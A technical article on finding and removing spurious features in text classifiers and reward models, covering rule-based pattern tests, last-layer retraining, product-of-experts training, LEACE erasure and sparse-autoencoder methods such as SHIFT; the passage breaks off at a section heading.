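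Other edits may have removed too little negation. In a published example about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o replaced "no one knows" and other negative wording with "cannot" and "unknown". The negation rule includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the new sentence counted as free of negation. If a classifier responds to negation in general, its prediction might hardly change after such an edit, and the test would then understate its reliance on negation.

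The pattern with the odds ratio of 10.01 was the only one that neither classifier used, according to the test. A strong correlation in the data need not affect the model, but this pattern, which Ravuru and Srivastava cite as evidence, is weak evidence of that. Removing it lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation did. The result was not statistically significant, but with only 27 texts, the test would detect an effect of that size about a third of the time. Every text with this pattern also contains "never", "none" or "no" in its second sentence, so it also has the negation pattern that BERT does use. The data therefore cannot show whether BERT uses the combination as well.

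### The null result on sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pipeline on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. GPT-4o proposed words such as "excellent", "superb", "stupid" and "terrible", and ten rules from each dataset passed the statistical tests, with odds ratios averaging about 5. Five of the rules for SST-2 and eight for IMDB had enough suitable texts to be tested on BERT, which used none of those tested. The average probability fell by 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

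The researchers had expected this, because these words express what the classifier is supposed to detect. They treat the result as evidence that verification keeps developers from removing legitimate features.

The design of the edits could also explain the null result. Each edit had to preserve the sentiment, so a review that lost the word "excellent" still had to praise the film in some other way. A classifier that responds to praise would give it the same score, even if "excellent" had contributed a great deal to the original score. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they usually contain plenty of other evidence. The null result therefore shows that BERT doesn't need these particular words when the rest of the review expresses the same opinion, but BERT may still use them when they are present.

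Two other findings in *UNMASK* count against the idea of a gate. Erasing the directions for the same eight IMDB patterns from BERT's embeddings lowered accuracy from 92.07% to 72.22%. The erasure probably removed much of the general sentiment signal too, so the drop does not prove reliance on single words, but it does show how closely the patterns are tied to what the classifier uses. On CivilComments, the toxicity dataset, the test classed derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" as a shortcut, although insults express toxicity in much the same way as "stupid" expresses a low opinion of a film. These terms had the largest effect of any pattern, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points.

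The paired edits measure whether a prediction stays the same after rewording, and it can change even when the classifier relies on an intended feature. If comments really stay toxic without the insults, the classifier is missing abuse that uses politer words and needs more examples of it, but it should not learn to disregard insults. GPT-4o had also proposed "excellent" as a pattern unrelated to sentiment, an obvious mistake that the statistical tests could not correct.

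Retraining BERT to rely less on the sentiment words barely changed its accuracy on IMDB, which was 92.07% before and between 91.8% and 92.1% after three of the repairs the researchers tried. On other sentiment datasets, the change ranged from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of almost 4. These figures come from a single training run.

### Three kinds of repair

**Retraining the last layer.** Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains a network's last layer, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much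 weight to the background.

DFR keeps the rest of the network and trains a new last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from every group. In the worked example, that means keeping 50 messages from each of the four groups. Formatting then predicts the correct label half the time, so the new layer gives it no weight. Counting each conflicting message nine times has the same effect.

The original method needs people to record which group each text belongs to, whereas in *UNMASK* the rules assign the groups. Their accuracy matters because Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that retraining the last layer brought no gain when the new data were as unbalanced as the original training data.

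**Training beside a bias-only model.** The product-of-experts method used here follows Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. Developers first train a small model that sees only the unwanted patterns. They then train the main model while multiplying the two models' probabilities:

combined probability of a label ∝ main model's probability × bias-only model's probability

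Suppose the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 90% in an ordinary example and 10% in a conflicting one. While the main model is undecided, the combined probabilities are also 90% and 10%, with losses of 0.1 and 2.3. Training therefore concentrates on the conflicting example, where the main model must give the correct label 90% to bring the combined probability to 50%. In the worked example, the bias-only model would already supply the 2.20 × formatting part of the score, so the main model would need to learn only 1.39 × the intended feature. After training, developers discard the bias-only model.

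This works well if the pattern and the rest of the text are independent given the label. Clark and colleagues broke this independence by adding a clue that showed when an artificial pattern was unreliable. On texts where it was unreliable, the main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model. It gave the label that the pattern indicated only 22.5% of the time, whereas an unbiased classifier would have given it a third of the time.

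The method can have very little effect on accuracy. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports results on SNLI with a bias-only model that used just the second sentence and was right 45.8% of the time. The main model's predictions matched the bias-only model's on 49.85% of examples after ordinary training and 45.00% after product-of-experts training, while accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%. A perfect classifier's predictions would match on 45.8%, so there was little excess agreement to remove.

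**Erasing a direction.** *LEACE* (2023) describes a way to change embeddings so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept. Let δ be the average embedding of texts with the concept minus the average of those without it. Let μ be the average of all embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. For a concept that is either present or absent, the new embedding is

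r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction measures how strongly the embedding x shows the concept, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ. After this subtraction, texts with and without the concept have the same average embedding. *LEACE* proves that equal averages are necessary and sufficient to stop every linear classifier from doing better than a constant guess, and that no other linear edit achieves this with a smaller average squared change.

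If the concept correlates with the label, however, δ also contains part of the difference between the labels. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that hiding the concept across the whole dataset then either destroys the linear signal for the label or leaves the concept detectable among examples with the same label. The paper suggests equalising the averages within each label instead, which recovered most of the lost accuracy on chest X-rays.

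Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, offer a version of LEACE that preserves the covariance between the embedding and the label. They also prove that this version and the original lead to the same predictions if developers then retrain a linear classifier without regularisation.

### How well the repairs worked

Ravuru and Srivastava applied these repairs to the patterns that passed the edit test. The table shows BERT's accuracy, averaged over three runs. The weighted product of experts also gives extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.

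| Training method | HANS | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| DFR | – | 37.9% | 71.8% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 71.3% | 66.0% |
| Weighted product of experts | 65.0% | 73.2% | 64.7% |
| LEACE | 57.3% | 35.2% | 65.4% |

The best result on HANS was a gain of 12.58 points, with a loss of less than 1.2 points on ordinary MNLI data. Half of the HANS pairs are entailments, so a classifier that always answers "entailment" would score 50%. In the other half, the first sentence does not entail the second, but the second reuses words from the first, copies a continuous stretch of it, or copies a whole clause. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced these three kinds of pair. BERT's average accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from about 5% to 37%, though its score on those that reuse words varied widely between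 runs. RoBERTa, which started at 74.5% on HANS, gained only 4 points.

On CivilComments, DFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues had raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1% using hand-labelled groups. The rules can therefore give a similar result, but we can't tell which groups are better because the two results come from separate experiments. Six of the ten rules contained identity terms, and together they covered all of the eight identities marked by the dataset's annotators except "male" and "female".

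A simpler search for words that correlate with toxicity found only insults in its top ten, and no identity terms. DFR with groups based on those words reached 64.8%, so the rules GPT-4o proposed gave some improvement over the simpler search.

The ranking of the methods reversed between the two tasks. On toxicity, DFR was best and the weighted product of experts was the worst of the repairs in the table. On inference, the weighted product of experts was best and DFR was harmful. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that BERT's embeddings already separate toxic from harmless comments well, so a new last layer is enough. In inference, the patterns are spread across three labels, and reweighting fixed embeddings cannot separate them.

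DFR may have failed on inference as much because of how Ravuru and Srivastava set it up as because of the task. Kirichenko and colleagues used the same basic method to improve BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 65.9% to 74.7%. They balanced the data on negation alone and used held-out examples, having found that reusing training data works less well. Ravuru and Srivastava instead pooled groups from nine rules and drew them from the training data.

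LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data by about 15 points. Joshi and colleagues had seen similar damage when they removed word overlap, a necessary feature in inference, from embeddings. On CivilComments, where identity terms matter less to most labels, LEACE improved performance on the worst group by 6 points.

Reducing reliance on the verified patterns did not always improve accuracy. On the paired edits, DFR reduced BERT's reliance by an average of 62% and the product of experts reduced it by 52%, but only the product of experts improved BERT's accuracy on inference. A classifier can also react less to edits because it has become less sure of its predictions in general.

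On CivilComments, the product of experts also raised fewer false alarms but missed more abuse when it used patterns from *UNMASK* rather than from simpler searches. For all eight identities, including black and LGBTQ people, it was more accurate on harmless comments, by up to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic ones, by up to 5.9 points. The average over all 16 groups does not show this shift, as the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

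Verifying the patterns added little to the repair. DFR reached 71.84% with the nine toxicity patterns that passed a stricter edit test and 70.67% with all ten, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

### Patterns in preference data

Reward models score chatbot replies, and companies use them to train chatbots. They learn from examples of replies that people preferred, so they can pick up superficial patterns in the same way as other classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the discovery and statistical stages on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and found different patterns in each of its subsets:

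| Subset | Pattern in the reply | Favours | Odds ratio | Share with that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Mathematics | "Step by step" | Chosen | 3.75 | 50% |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 47% |

The percentages in the last column have different baselines. *RewardBench 2* (2025) explains that only one reply in four is correct in most of the benchmark. Always guessing "rejected" would be right 75% of the time, so 82% is a modest improvement. The 50% for "step by step" is a larger one, at twice the 25% expected by chance.

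These patterns are in a benchmark, and the researchers did not test whether any reward model uses them. Some may be legitimate. For example, apologies in the safety subset often accompany refusals to reveal personal information, and refusing is probably the right answer there.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) started from the scores a reward model gave to 50 pairs of replies and identified six possible biases. The researchers then had GPT-4o add each bias to rejected replies without improving their substance. They retrained reward models on these replies and compared the results with retraining on the same amount of general preference data.

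Reducing reliance on a surface pattern can also remove useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods weakened the link between a reply's length and its score. Both methods lowered overall accuracy at predicting people's preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer reply. A long reply may be padded or may contain more information, and the two can't be distinguished by word count alone.

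### What rules and edits miss

The paired edits often removed several patterns at once. If a comment contained an insult, a racial term and an interjection, GPT-4o could delete all three, and the whole drop in probability counted towards each. The reported effects are therefore upper limits. For example, removing interjections such as "wow" along with other patterns lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 24 points, but removing only the interjections had no significant effect.

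The rules also limit what the search can find. In the RewardBench 2 subset that tests whether replies follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidates passed. Either the subset contains no superficial patterns, or it contains some that a line of Python cannot express. A rule can check for the word "italics" or count the words in a reply, but it cannot detect an academic tone, a medical topic or a formatting request that uses words the rule doesn't list.

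## Finding unintended features inside a language model and deleting them

Language models respond to concepts that simple rules miss, so researchers can look for unintended features in a model's embeddings instead of in the text. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions chosen from many. Each direction, called a latent, ideally stands for one concept. If a latent responds to formatting requests, a developer can check how much weight a classifier gives it and then delete it.

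### Why each entry of an embedding mixes concepts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) explains the mixing of concepts through the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a language model represents each concept as a direction, and these directions overlap. This works because any one text contains only a few concepts.

Suppose an embedding has two entries and has to represent three concepts:

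| Concept | Direction |
|---|---|
| Formatting request | (1, 0) |
| Medical topic | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Polite tone | (−0.5, −0.87) |

If the first entry is −0.5, the text could be medical or polite. Comparing the whole embedding with each direction, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, is more informative. A text that is only medical then scores 1 for the medical topic and −0.5 for each of the other concepts. Replacing negative scores with zero correctly leaves only the medical topic's score.

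A text that is both medical and polite has the embedding (−1, 0). It scores 0.5 for each of those concepts and −1 for formatting, so both concepts are still detectable at half strength. If a text contains all three concepts, the directions cancel and the embedding is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In practice, nobody knows the directions in advance, and the SAE has to learn them. Its encoder turns an embedding x into a list of activations z, one for each latent:

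z = ReLU(W·x + b)

W and b are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the embedding by adding up the latents' directions dⱼ, each multiplied by its activation, and a constant c:

x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + c

Training minimises the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term penalises differences between the embedding and its reconstruction. The second penalises activations, so that only a few latents are active for each embedding. Training needs no labels or list of concepts. For Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model whose embeddings have 2,304 entries, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time. Such SAEs usually process each token's embedding separately, so a developer classifying a whole text has to combine the activations from its tokens.

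The penalty also weakens the activations. If a text contains a single concept with strength a, and dⱼ has length 1, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a concept of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.9, and a concept of strength 0.08 gets none. The missing part stays in the error, x − x̂. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes alternatives to this penalty, such as keeping a fixed number of the largest activations.

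To find out what a latent represents, people or language models summarise the texts that activate it most, but the summary can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that picked out Italian examples almost perfectly, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Latents also don't always match concepts one to one. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two common failures. In "splitting", several latents share one concept. In "absorption", a specialised latent takes over part of a broader one. For example, a latent for animals might not activate on texts about dogs because a dog latent already covers them. A developer who deletes the one latent labelled "formatting" may therefore leave much of that concept in the model.

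### A formatting latent in a harmfulness classifier

Preliminary experiments by Bricken and colleagues show how an SAE can reveal an unintended feature nobody was looking for. The team trained a logistic regression on latents to recognise harmful prompts. When they looked at the texts that activated the most heavily weighted latents, they found the academic-formatting latent, which predicted "harmless".

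When the team set this latent to zero and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the test sets, but the effect was neutral on two of the synthetic sets and a set of human-written prompts. Bricken and colleagues concluded that several of their datasets probably shared the same spurious correlation. In the worked example's terms, formatting still predicted the correct label often enough in those datasets to be above the break-even point. A developer who tested only on those datasets would have kept the latent.

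Deletion neither improved nor worsened performance on the human-written prompts, which are a better guide to real use. Formatting requests may have been rare in those prompts, or their correlation with the label may have been close to the break-even point. The latent also helped the team find a weakness in both kinds of classifier they had trained, those using latents and those using the original embeddings.

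The classifier that used latents had its largest advantage over the one that used the original embeddings on prompts in unfamiliar forms. Bricken and colleagues translated one synthetic test set into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64. The ROC AUC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, was 0.96 with latents and 0.90 with the original embeddings. But on the human-written prompts, when both classifiers used a larger model, the one that used the original embeddings did slightly better.

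One reason may be how the team combined activations across tokens. They represented each prompt by each latent's highest activation on any token, which gave the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt as using the last token alone. This improved results on the synthetic data, but using the last token worked better on the human-written prompts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the extra latents let the classifier overfit to the synthetic data, including its spurious correlations.

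A classifier trained only on the SAE's error, the part of the embedding that the latents miss, did about as well as one trained on the latents. Bricken and colleagues did not investigate this, but suggested that the sparsity penalty leaves a small part of every concept in the error, like the missing 0.1 in the example above. If so, deleting a latent removes most of the concept, but a classifier could learn to use the small part that remains.

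### Deleting the latents that a person judges irrelevant

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turned this kind of inspection into a general procedure called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. Unlike reweighting, SHIFT does not need training examples in which the intended and unintended features disagree. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's loss on the training data.
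2. Have a person inspect the most influential latents and judge whether each is relevant to the task.
3. Set the activations of the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If accuracy has suffered, retrain the classifier's last layer on the same training data.

The exact way to do step 1 would be to delete each latent in turn and run the model again, but there are too many latents for that. Marks and colleagues instead estimated the effect from the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the latent's activation changes:

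effect of deletion ≈ gradient × (0 − activation)

For example, if a latent has an activation of 2 and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of activation, deleting the latent raises the loss by about 0.6. The gradient may change as the activation falls to zero, so they averaged the gradient over ten points.

Deleting latent j in step 3 means subtracting zⱼdⱼ from the embedding and leaving the rest unchanged. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against replacing the embedding with the SAE's reconstruction, because that also discards the part of the embedding the SAE fails to reconstruct. A change in accuracy could then come from that loss or from deleting the latent.

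Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on the biographies dataset. Their training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They trained classifiers on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. They judged 55 of the 67 influential latents in Pythia irrelevant to profession, and 43 of the 46 in Gemma. Many of these related to language associated with women.

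The table gives accuracy on the test data in per cent. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, with professor counted as male and nurse as female, so 50% means the classifier ignores gender.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
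| Deleting random latents | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
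| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT did almost as well as training on balanced data. Deleting the same number of random latents had almost no effect, so the gain depended on which latents were deleted. Marks and colleagues could not interpret individual neurons, and even choosing neurons with the help of balanced labels worked badly, because the neurons that encoded gender also encoded profession.

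The concept bottleneck, which classifies a text only by its similarity to a list of concepts, was a strong competitor. On Gemma it beat SHIFT by a wide margin until the researchers retrained the last layer of the SHIFT classifier. SHIFT had removed all but three of Gemma's influential latents, which probably lowered its accuracy. Retraining raised accuracy from 76.0% to 95.0%, even though gender still predicted profession perfectly in the retraining data. The deletions had presumably removed so much of the gender signal that profession was now easier to learn.

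SHIFT can only remove latents that a person can inspect. In a 2024 version of the paper, the SAEs' errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the embeddings, and nobody can inspect that part latent by latent. Marks and colleagues also note that different people may label the same latent differently.

### Whether the biography test needs an SAE

In these biographies, a few words such as "he", "she" and "Mr" carry most of the information about gender, so an SAE that only recognised individual words could pass the test. Researchers who repeated the Pythia experiment found this to be largely true. Deleting only the ten irrelevant latents at the model's input, before it combines information from different tokens, gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from deleting all 55. Deleting only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

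They also tried a method that doesn't use an SAE. They removed pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then trained a classifier on the same data, which contained only male professors and female nurses. Its accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

This result used embeddings from an early layer of the model. With the later layer that Marks and colleagues used, accuracy was only 86.5%. A developer without balanced test data would have no obvious way to know which layer to choose. Deleting words also requires someone to realise that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody knows what the unintended feature is. But this is a weak defence of SHIFT for the biographies, since anyone who compared word counts between the two classes would soon notice "he" and "she".

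The critics conclude that this dataset is too easy to show SHIFT's value, not that SHIFT is a bad method. They suggest harder tests in which the feature can't be reduced to single words, such as detecting deception or separating correctness from flattery in reward models.

*SAEBench* (2025) turned the experiment into an automatic benchmark and added a second dataset, Amazon product reviews. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that deletion achieves:

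score = (accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 on Pythia but 0.30 on Gemma. The benchmark no longer tests whether unintended features can be discovered, because it selects latents with the help of a classifier trained on labels for the spurious feature. A high score shows that an SAE has isolated a known concept cleanly.

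Other work has replaced the human judge with a language model. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) found a correlation of 0.81 between scores before and after the model filtered the latents, so the filter did not greatly change which SAEs scored best. The SAEs reached 85% of their final score in the first tenth of training, which may be further evidence that the task depends mostly on common latents that an SAE learns early.

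Rare concepts may need a specialised SAE. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that an SAE specialised for rare concepts raised worst-group accuracy on the biographies to 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for a general one. The experiment used balanced labels to choose which latents to delete, so it provides little evidence about whether a person would have found them.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

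If latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a classifier trained on them might need fewer examples and cope better with new data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, mostly with embeddings from the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they tried several standard methods, such as logistic regression, and kept whichever did best on validation data. When they added classifiers trained on latents to the options, one of these was chosen on 14 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. Latents did not help on average when training examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

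SAEs did expose spurious correlations, though. In a task to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, a latent that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation had a suspiciously high AUC of 0.82. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the data and found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In another task, a latent for strings of numbers helped to identify headlines from the Obama administration.

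Kantamneni and colleagues could have found the punctuation problem without an SAE. They ran an ordinary logistic regression, trained on the original embeddings, over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and the highest-scoring tokens were again mostly punctuation marks. They acknowledge that this simpler method is limited because logistic regression learns a single direction, so its top-scoring tokens show only the strongest pattern. If a toxicity detector relied on formatting, politeness and length, the top tokens might show only formatting, whereas an SAE could show all three separately.

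Deleting suspicious latents recovered only a small part of the performance lost on shifted data. For three tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by relevance and dropped the least relevant. AUC on shifted test data rose by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, while the third task seemed to need all eight latents.

A larger problem was that relevant latents failed too. On the task of recognising whether a sentence mentions a living room, the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Bricken and colleagues found the opposite with translated prompts. A latent can represent an intended feature but respond only to the form in which that feature appeared in the SAE's training data.

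Kantamneni and colleagues offer two explanations for the better results in the earlier note by Bricken and colleagues. First, Bricken and colleagues studied only one task, and latents do perform better on some tasks. Second, their comparison may have favoured latents because they took the maximum over tokens both for each latent and for each entry of the original embeddings. This makes sense for latents, where a high value means that a concept appeared somewhere in the text. But an entry of the original embeddings mixes many concepts, so its maximum has no clear meaning.

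The results depended heavily on the comparison. With only the last token, latents beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. Taking the maximum over tokens raised this to 19.6%. When Kantamneni and colleagues also combined the original embeddings across tokens, using learned weights for each token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report more favourable results on safety tasks, including detecting toxic text and harmful prompts. They added up each latent's activations over all tokens and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. Logistic regression on these yes-or-no values beat both word frequencies and the last token's original embedding. For toxicity detection in several languages, F1 was 0.85 to 0.90 with latents and 0.80 to 0.85 with the embeddings.

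The latents in this comparison came from every token, but the embeddings came only from the last one. Some of the latents' advantage may therefore come from covering more of the text. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both groups tried combining tokens, so this alone can't explain why they disagree, and that only an experiment with the same models, data and classifiers could settle the question. Gallifant and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on English lost 15–20% of their F1 score on Spanish, Russian and German.

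In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) obtained more interpretable concepts by training an SAE together with a classifier, but they compared this method with other ways of finding concepts, not with ordinary classifiers. On artificial data, where researchers know the true features, simple classifiers are clearly better than SAEs at detecting them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.974 for logistic regression on common features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. However, logistic regression had the advantage of labels for each feature, which a developer lacks when the unintended feature is unknown.

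A latent is learned without the labels, which can make it useful for finding labelling errors. Kantamneni and colleagues found that many sentences in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English seemed to be mislabelled. Logistic regression could also reveal the errors, but a single latent for ungrammatical text was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

Developers who know which feature they want to detect should therefore start with an ordinary classifier, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend. SAEs are more promising for listing unknown candidates, but there are other ways to do this too. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for the direction that produces the strongest training signal when developers adapt a language model to a task. It assumes that a spurious correlation is one that the model's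 earlier training gave it no reason to expect. This assumption might not hold for academic formatting, because a language model could reasonably associate academic style with harmless requests, as Bricken and colleagues remark.

### Latents that change with the random seed

Chance can also affect whether an audit finds an unintended feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same embeddings from GPT-2, an older language model, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents were not close to this average. Many reappeared in almost all the other SAEs, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

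The unstable latents tended to respond to surface patterns. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of them and 11.3% of the stable latents, which more often responded to phrases or broader topics. Deleting unstable latents had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many because they were active less often.

This makes unintended features harder to find, because many of them are surface patterns. A punctuation habit may have its own latent in one SAE but not in another. The habit has little effect on GPT-2's next-word predictions, but a classifier can still give it a large weight.

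Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of SAEs trained with different seeds cover much the same region of the embedding space, though they divide it differently. The information therefore remains when the seed changes. Deleting the whole region would remove far too much, because its effective dimension is about 60% of the embedding's.

Korznikov and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether latents reflect what a model has learned. They trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting points. These did almost as well as normal SAEs on standard tests, scoring 0.87 versus 0.90 for how easy the latents were to interpret, 0.69 versus 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing them. In SHIFT, deleting random latents from a normal SAE had no effect, so the choice of latents matters. Testing whether the SAE also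 needed normal training would require repeating SHIFT with one of these partly random SAEs.

Rare features are especially easy to miss. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial data in which some features were much more common than others. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, although the reconstructions still accounted for 71% of the variance. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a search for unintended features was complete.

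Better training may help. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a training method that makes latents more stable. The method also improved the removal of spurious correlations on Pythia, but on Gemma it helped only when more than about 110 latents were active at a time. Gerasimov and colleagues instead built new SAEs from the latents that reappeared most often across seeds. These SAEs reconstructed embeddings nearly as well as ordinary ones, but selecting for stability could discard latents for substrings and punctuation, which an auditor needs to see.

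## Penalising the classifier's weights on unintended features

If developers do not want a classifier to use an SAE latent, they can subtract the latent from the embedding, as in SHIFT, or penalise the classifier for putting weight on the latent's direction. Wu and colleagues do both, in a method they call self-regularisation. It does not require training examples in which intended and unintended features conflict, or anyone to inspect individual latents. The method clearly improved toxicity detection on new data, but it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from penalising the right latents.

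### From embeddings to a penalty

Wu and colleagues took their embeddings from the 16th of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model, and represented each text by the embedding of its last token. Their method has five steps:

1. **Pre-train an SAE.** They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on about 711,000 queries from public datasets. Each embedding x is rebuilt from at most 20 latents. A latent has a single direction w, which serves both to detect it and to rebuild the embedding, so its activation is ReLU(x·w).
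2. **Fine-tune it on the task.** Many latents never activate on the task's training texts. These "dead" latents learn to rebuild the residual, r = x − x̂, which is the part of the embedding that the other latents miss. For each embedding, the 20 dead latents that best match it produce an estimate r̂, and 0.1 × ‖r − r̂‖² is added to the SAE's usual loss.
3. **Rate each latent.** A language model reads the excerpts that activate a latent most and rates its relevance to the task. Latents with low ratings form the unintended set, C⁻.
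4. **Subtract the unintended latents.** The classifier receives x₊ = x − Σ ReLU(x·w_c) w_c, where the sum covers every latent c in C⁻.
5. **Penalise the weights.** The classifier is a logistic regression with weights θ, and training minimises

cross-entropy(y, f(x₊)) + β · ‖θ·W₋‖₁

W₋ contains the directions of all the unintended latents, and ‖θ·W₋‖₁ is the sum of |θ·w_c| over them. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the only unintended direction is (1, 0) and a text has the embedding (2, 1). The latent's activation is 2, so the classifier receives (0, 1). If its weights are (0.5, 1), the penalty is 0.5β.

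Fine-tuning made the SAE fit each task much better. On the toxicity data, it cut the number of dead latents from 29,498 to 12,185 and the normalised reconstruction error from 0.45 to 0.23. On the much smaller diagnosis data, 25,056 latents remained dead.

In the earlier worked example, where the two features are in separate columns, this kind of penalty works very well. Once β exceeds about 0.10, the classifier follows the intended feature whenever the two conflict. Above about 0.26, the weight on the unintended feature is zero, while the weight on the intended one is still 1.39. Accuracy on new data is then 80% however the unintended feature behaves there, which no penalty that treats both weights alike could achieve.

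In practice, the weights may not reach zero. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that adding a sum of absolute weights to the loss produces weights near zero, not exactly zero. It describes a classifier trained directly on latents, with a different update after each training step:

w ← sign(w) · max(|w| − ηλ, 0)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. Any weight smaller than ηλ becomes exactly zero. The paper also reports that with Adam, a common training algorithm, stronger penalties stopped making the classifier sparser. Wu and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so anyone repeating their method should measure θ·w_c after training to check that it is small.

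### What the rater is told

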